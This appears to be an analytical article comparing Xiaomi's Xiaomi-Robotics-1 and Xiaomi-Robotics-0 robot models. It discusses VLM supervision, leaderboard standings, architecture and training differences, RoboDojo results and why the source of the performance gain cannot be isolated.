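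Shen and colleagues tested whether better decisions would help by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervise the robot, without changing Xiaomi's weights. The supervisor checks the camera images at regular intervals. If the robot is stuck or has chosen the wrong object, the supervisor rewords the instruction. If that fails, it can briefly move the arm itself. The success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. On unseen combinations of skills, the robot succeeded in 34 of 64 attempts, up from 21.

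With a supervisor, the robot solved 37 scenes that the model had failed alone, and failed 11 that the model had solved alone. In 12 of the 37, the supervisor only reworded the instruction, and Xiaomi's model generated every movement. In one case, the robot had touched a tap without turning it on, and it succeeded when given a narrower command to turn on the sink tap. In such cases the model could already make the movement but did not make it when given the original command. Repeating the original instruction at regular intervals, without a supervisor, gave a success rate of 56.5%, so the overall gain does not come from prompting the robot more often.

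The wrong choices could mean that Qwen3-VL lost some of its knowledge of objects and language during training, but the original Qwen3-VL might have confused the same knobs.

Supervision is expensive because an average attempt took 71 requests to GPT-6 Astra for less than a minute of simulated motion. A home robot would have to wait for many of those answers or use a smaller supervisor. With the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, success rose only to 63.0%.

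### Leaderboards since July

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was first on the RoboCasa365 leaderboard on 15 July 2026. By 3 October it was second, with 57.4% against 58.1% for Paimon-0, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Shu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Axiom-0*. Paimon-0 did better on unseen combinations (36.7% against 32.1%) and slightly worse on the other two groups. The overall gap of 0.7 points is too small to rank the two reliably. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers re-evaluated the LY-GWM entry with 30 attempts per task. With the resulting total of 1,500 attempts, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

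Other systems have since moved well ahead. The table combines results that Shen and colleagues and Shu and colleagues report.

| System | Success on RoboCasa365 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| HexaShell | 85.6% | A VLM writes control code, with a page of notes for each task |
| EmbodiedRSI | 77.0% | Robot trials guide changes to the system's code and skills |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 70.5% | A VLM supervises the unchanged model |
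| minionx | 62.6% | A VLA without a supervisor |
| Axiom-0 | 62.3% | Further training of Xiaomi's released weights |
| Paimon-0 | 58.1% | A separate robot policy |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | The original model |

The systems had different scenes and different amounts of preparation, so the table is not a strict ranking. Without its notes on each task, HexaShell drops to 59.3%, close to what Xiaomi's model achieves alone. Among VLAs that work without a supervisor, minionx leads Xiaomi-Robotics-1 by about 5 points.

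Another team, Shu and colleagues, built Axiom-0 from the open weights. They added a small network that refines the VLM's stored values before the DiT uses them, and trained the VLM to match the features of a model that specialises in spatial structure. Training took 18,000 steps on 32 GPUs and used only RoboCasa365's training set. The success rate rose on all three task groups, including from 32.1% to 37.6% on unseen combinations. The team did not train the original design for the same number of extra steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training alone.

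All of these outside results come from simulation. RoboDojo also offers 18 real-world tasks on three commercial robot arms, so a laboratory outside Xiaomi could test the open weights on physical hardware that Xiaomi did not choose.

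## How the design differs from Xiaomi-Robotics-0

Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February 2026, five months before Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The two models are similar in size and general layout, but Xiaomi designed the first to make a particular robot work quickly and smoothly on a task the model had trained on extensively, and the second to let a robot work in an unfamiliar home without further training.

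### How Xiaomi trained the earlier model

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes a model with 4.7 billion parameters. Its VLM is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and its 16-layer DiT attends to the keys and values of the VLM's last 16 layers. If the VLM has 4.4 billion parameters, as it does in the 5B version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the DiT has about 300 million, half as many as the DiT in that version.

A shallow DiT saves time because layers run one after another and the DiT runs five times per chunk. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 goes through 36 + 5 × 16 = 116 layers for each chunk, compared with 36 + 5 × 36 = 216 in the 5B version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. But its DiT cannot use the VLM's first 20 layers, which tend to keep more visual detail.

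The robot data for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came from public datasets, such as DROID and MolmoAct, and from Xiaomi's own teleoperation. It contains about 200 million timesteps, each with images and a movement, or about 1,850 hours at 30 timesteps per second. Xiaomi's teleoperation data consisted of 338 hours of taking apart Lego structures and 400 hours of folding towels, so these two tasks made up about 40% of the total. The gripper data for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is about 54 times as long as the whole earlier robot dataset and covers more than 260 tasks.

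Cai and colleagues pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in two steps. They first trained the VLM to predict movements through Choice Policies, while also training it on images with text. They then froze the VLM, so that errors from the untrained DiT could not damage it, and trained the DiT from scratch by flow matching. During this second step, the VLM's input contained only images and the instruction, so the DiT had no predicted movements to copy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trains both networks together and needs an attention mask to prevent this copying.

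Training in two steps also means running the VLM over the robot data twice, which joint training avoids. The second run takes about a third as much compute as the first, because a frozen network needs about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. That extra compute is manageable for 1,850 hours of data but substantial for 100,000.

For post-training, the team unfroze all of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and trained it only on recordings from one robot. Xiaomi's project page for the model describes this stage as adapting it to a specific task. Training took 80,000 steps for folding towels and 40,000 for taking apart Lego. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 calls this kind of training fine-tuning, and uses "post-training" for a broader stage that covers several robots and many household jobs.

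| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Fast, smooth movement on a particular robot | Household tasks in unfamiliar places |
| Parameters | 4.7 billion | 5.1 billion |
| DiT | 16 layers, connected to the VLM's last 16 | 36 layers, connected to all 36 |
| Training order | VLM, then DiT with the VLM frozen | VLM and DiT together |
| Movement data in pre-training | About 200 million timesteps from robots | Over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers |
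| Ratio of vision-language to movement data | 1:6 | 1:9 |
| Text paired with movements in pre-training | Instructions | Automatic descriptions of changes in the scene |
| Post-training | One robot and one task | Several robots and many tasks |
| Simulation tests | LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv | RoboCasa, RoboCasa365, VLABench, RoboDojo |
| Tests on real robots | Taking apart Lego, folding towels | Four household tasks in new places, four tasks after fine-tuning |

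### What Xiaomi kept

Both models use Qwen3-VL, five-step flow matching, and Choice Policies. Xiaomi also fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with the asynchronous method that was the main contribution of the February paper.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also reuses the vision-language dataset, which has more than 80 million samples that train the VLM to locate objects, answer questions, write captions and reason about robot tasks. Cai and colleagues cross-checked the object locations with three detection systems. They made some of the samples from robot recordings, because pictures from a wrist camera look quite different from most photographs.

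The Xiaomi-Robotics-0 paper also gives several settings that Xiaomi has not published for pre-training Xiaomi-Robotics-1. On the real robot, a chunk had 30 actions and lasted one second, and the model received images from three cameras, one on each wrist and one viewing the whole scene. Pre-training took 40,000 steps with a batch size of 32,768, which comes to 1.3 billion samples. These settings are a starting point for a team building something similar, but they do not transfer directly. Xiaomi itself used chunks of 10 actions for LIBERO and CALVIN and 4 for SimplerEnv. At 30 moments per second, 100,000 hours of data contain 10.8 billion moments, so 1.3 billion samples would cover only about a tenth of them once.

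### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did very well on the simulation benchmarks that its developers chose. On LIBERO, a set of tasks for one robot arm, it succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, compared with 98.2% for the next-best model. On CALVIN, which measures how many of five consecutive instructions a robot completes, it averaged 4.80 after training in all four simulated environments and 4.75 when the test environment was missing from its training data. On SimplerEnv, where models trained on real recordings are tested in simulated copies of the recorded scenes, its averages ranged from 74.7% to 85.5%.

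On the real robot, Cai and colleagues measured throughput, the number of bricks sorted or towels folded per minute. Throughput depends on speed as well as success, which suits a model built for real-time execution. In the Lego test, π0.5 and all versions of Xiaomi's model had similar success rates, but the asynchronous version with Xiaomi's modifications sorted bricks fastest. That version also folded 1.2 towels per minute, compared with about 1 for the others, or roughly 72 towels against 60 in the hour each was tested. If successful folds came at random times, chance would produce a gap that wide about 30% of the time. Folding times are more regular than that, so the evidence is somewhat stronger, but it is still limited to one hour per version.

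The benchmark paper *RoboDojo* reports much weaker results. After training on the benchmark's own demonstrations, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 4.18% of attempts in simulation. People steering the simulated robot by hand succeeded in 76.03%, so most of the tasks were possible. Twelve of the tasks come in a standard version and a randomised one, which changes the objects, lighting and background and adds up to 25 distracting items. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 13.81 points in the standard scenes and 1.05 in the randomised ones, a drop of 92%, compared with 72% for π0.5. The environments differ far less from one another in CALVIN, where a new environment had seemed to hardly matter.

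The RoboDojo team also tested the model on three real two-armed robots, and it succeeded in 7 of 180 trials. It failed all ten attempts at taking apart Lego, one of the 18 tasks. Its pre-training data included 338 hours of Lego recordings, but they came from Xiaomi's robot. For the robot in this test, it had 100 demonstrations of the task, and the benchmark's demonstrations total about an hour per task on average. Skill at a task on one robot evidently did not carry over to another with so little new data. Xiaomi's later work on hand-held data and aligned gripper frames is meant to address this weakness.

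### The test of vision-language skills

Cai and colleagues also tested how much of its vision-language ability the VLM kept after pre-training, a test Xiaomi did not report for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. They compared the model on ten benchmarks with the original Qwen3-VL and a version trained only on robot data.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-VL | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Without vision-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
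| ERQA (reasoning about physical scenes) | 40.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is in a picture) | 89.7 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 92.7 | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 76.8 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 76.5 | 71.0 | 0.0 |

The pre-trained model recognises objects as well as the original VLM but scores 13 points lower on science questions and 18 points lower on charts, so Xiaomi's project page overstates the result when it says the two models match. The small gain on ERQA is three more correct answers out of 400. Poorer chart reading is a reasonable trade-off for a household robot.

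POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of zero therefore means that the model no longer gave usable answers. It does not measure how much the network could still recognise. Its keys and values might still have encoded, for example, that a shoe was in the picture. The result does show that training on robot data alone destroys the VLM's ability to answer in words, and that mixing in one vision-language sample for every six robot samples largely prevents this.

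Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may not be as well protected against forgetting, because it trains on a smaller share of vision-language data and far more movement data. But it keeps some vision-language data in post-training, whereas Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used none. Cai and colleagues tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 before post-training, so its finished Lego and towel models may have forgotten much more, though this would matter little for a robot that only folds towels.

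### Comparing the two models directly

Xiaomi reported no results for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on LIBERO, CALVIN or SimplerEnv, so the two models cannot be compared on those benchmarks. LIBERO would be of little use anyway, because a better model could beat Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by at most 1.3 points. Both models have results on RoboDojo's simulated tasks and on Xiaomi's four fine-tuning tasks.

On RoboDojo, the average score rose from 6.93 to 20.07 points and the success rate from 4.18% to 13.93%.

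| RoboDojo area | Xiaomi-Robotics-0, success | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 5.56% | 17.00% | 3.1 times |
| Precision | 4.58% | 18.83% | 4.1 times |
| Long tasks | 6.92% | 23.67% | 3.4 times |
| Memory | 3.67% | 6.56% | 1.8 times |
| Open instructions | 0.17% | 3.58% | 21 times |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1's smallest relative gain over Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is on memory tasks, and neither model has a memory. Its largest is on open instructions, where Xiaomi-Robotics-0 almost never succeeded. The percentages there are consistent with 2 successes in 1,200 attempts for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and 43 in 1,200 for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a difference too large to be due to chance.

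The benchmark's training set contains only 3,500 demonstrations, or 20.7 hours, so what a model learned beforehand should make a considerable difference. However, the RoboDojo team fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-0, while Xiaomi fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi knows its own model and may have found better settings, so part of the gap could come from the fine-tuning. The combined generalisation score also doesn't show whether Xiaomi-Robotics-1 loses less performance in randomised scenes or is better in all scenes.

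The clearest difference on the four fine-tuning tasks was in loading laundry with the smaller dataset, where one model succeeded in eight of ten trials and the other in none. A split this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The two models had different training before fine-tuning. Xiaomi fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 after post-training on data that included robots driving around homes, but fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-0 directly after pre-training, where the company's own recordings covered only Lego and towels. Loading laundry involves driving, so Xiaomi-Robotics-0 probably had to learn much more from the same few hours of data.

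### Which change caused the gain?

Xiaomi changed the data, the network and the training order at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Even with all the design changes treated as one, the problem remains. Let y be the success rate, with a first index of 1 for the new data and a second index of 1 for the new design. The total gain is then

$$y_{11}-y_{00}=(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{01}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00})$$

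The three brackets are the effect of the new data alone, the effect of the new design alone, and any additional effect of combining them. On RoboDojo, the left side is 13.93 − 4.18 = 9.75 points. Nobody has measured the new data with the old design, or the old data with the new design, so very different explanations fit the results. The table shows two of these explanations, using invented values in the middle rows.

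| Model | If data did most of the work | If the combination did |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, old design | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| New data, old design | 12% | 5% |
| Old data, new design | 5% | 5% |
| New data, new design | 13.93% | 13.93% |

The possibility in the right-hand column is realistic, because a 36-layer DiT might learn nothing extra from 1,850 hours of recordings, while a 16-layer one might be too small to benefit from 100,000. Treating the network and the training order as separate factors would give eight combinations, of which Xiaomi has tested two. "Data" also combines several changes, since the new recordings differ in amount, device, variety and type of caption, and post-training added about 10,000 more hours.

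Xiaomi's scaling tests help a little with this question, because they show that the gripper stage matters within the new design. But the model that skipped that stage still differs from Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in having the deeper DiT and the broad post-training. Total size alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because it grew by less than a tenth, and nearly all of that growth was in the DiT.

An outside team could test part of this without Xiaomi's private recordings. It could train both designs on the 2,000 hours of gripper data that Simple AI released, then fine-tune each on RoboDojo's demonstrations with the same settings. Any performance gap would come from the design. Repeating this for the newer design with the same number of hours from public robot datasets would show how much the data source matters. At that scale, neither experiment could rule out that the deeper DiT helps only with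 far more data.
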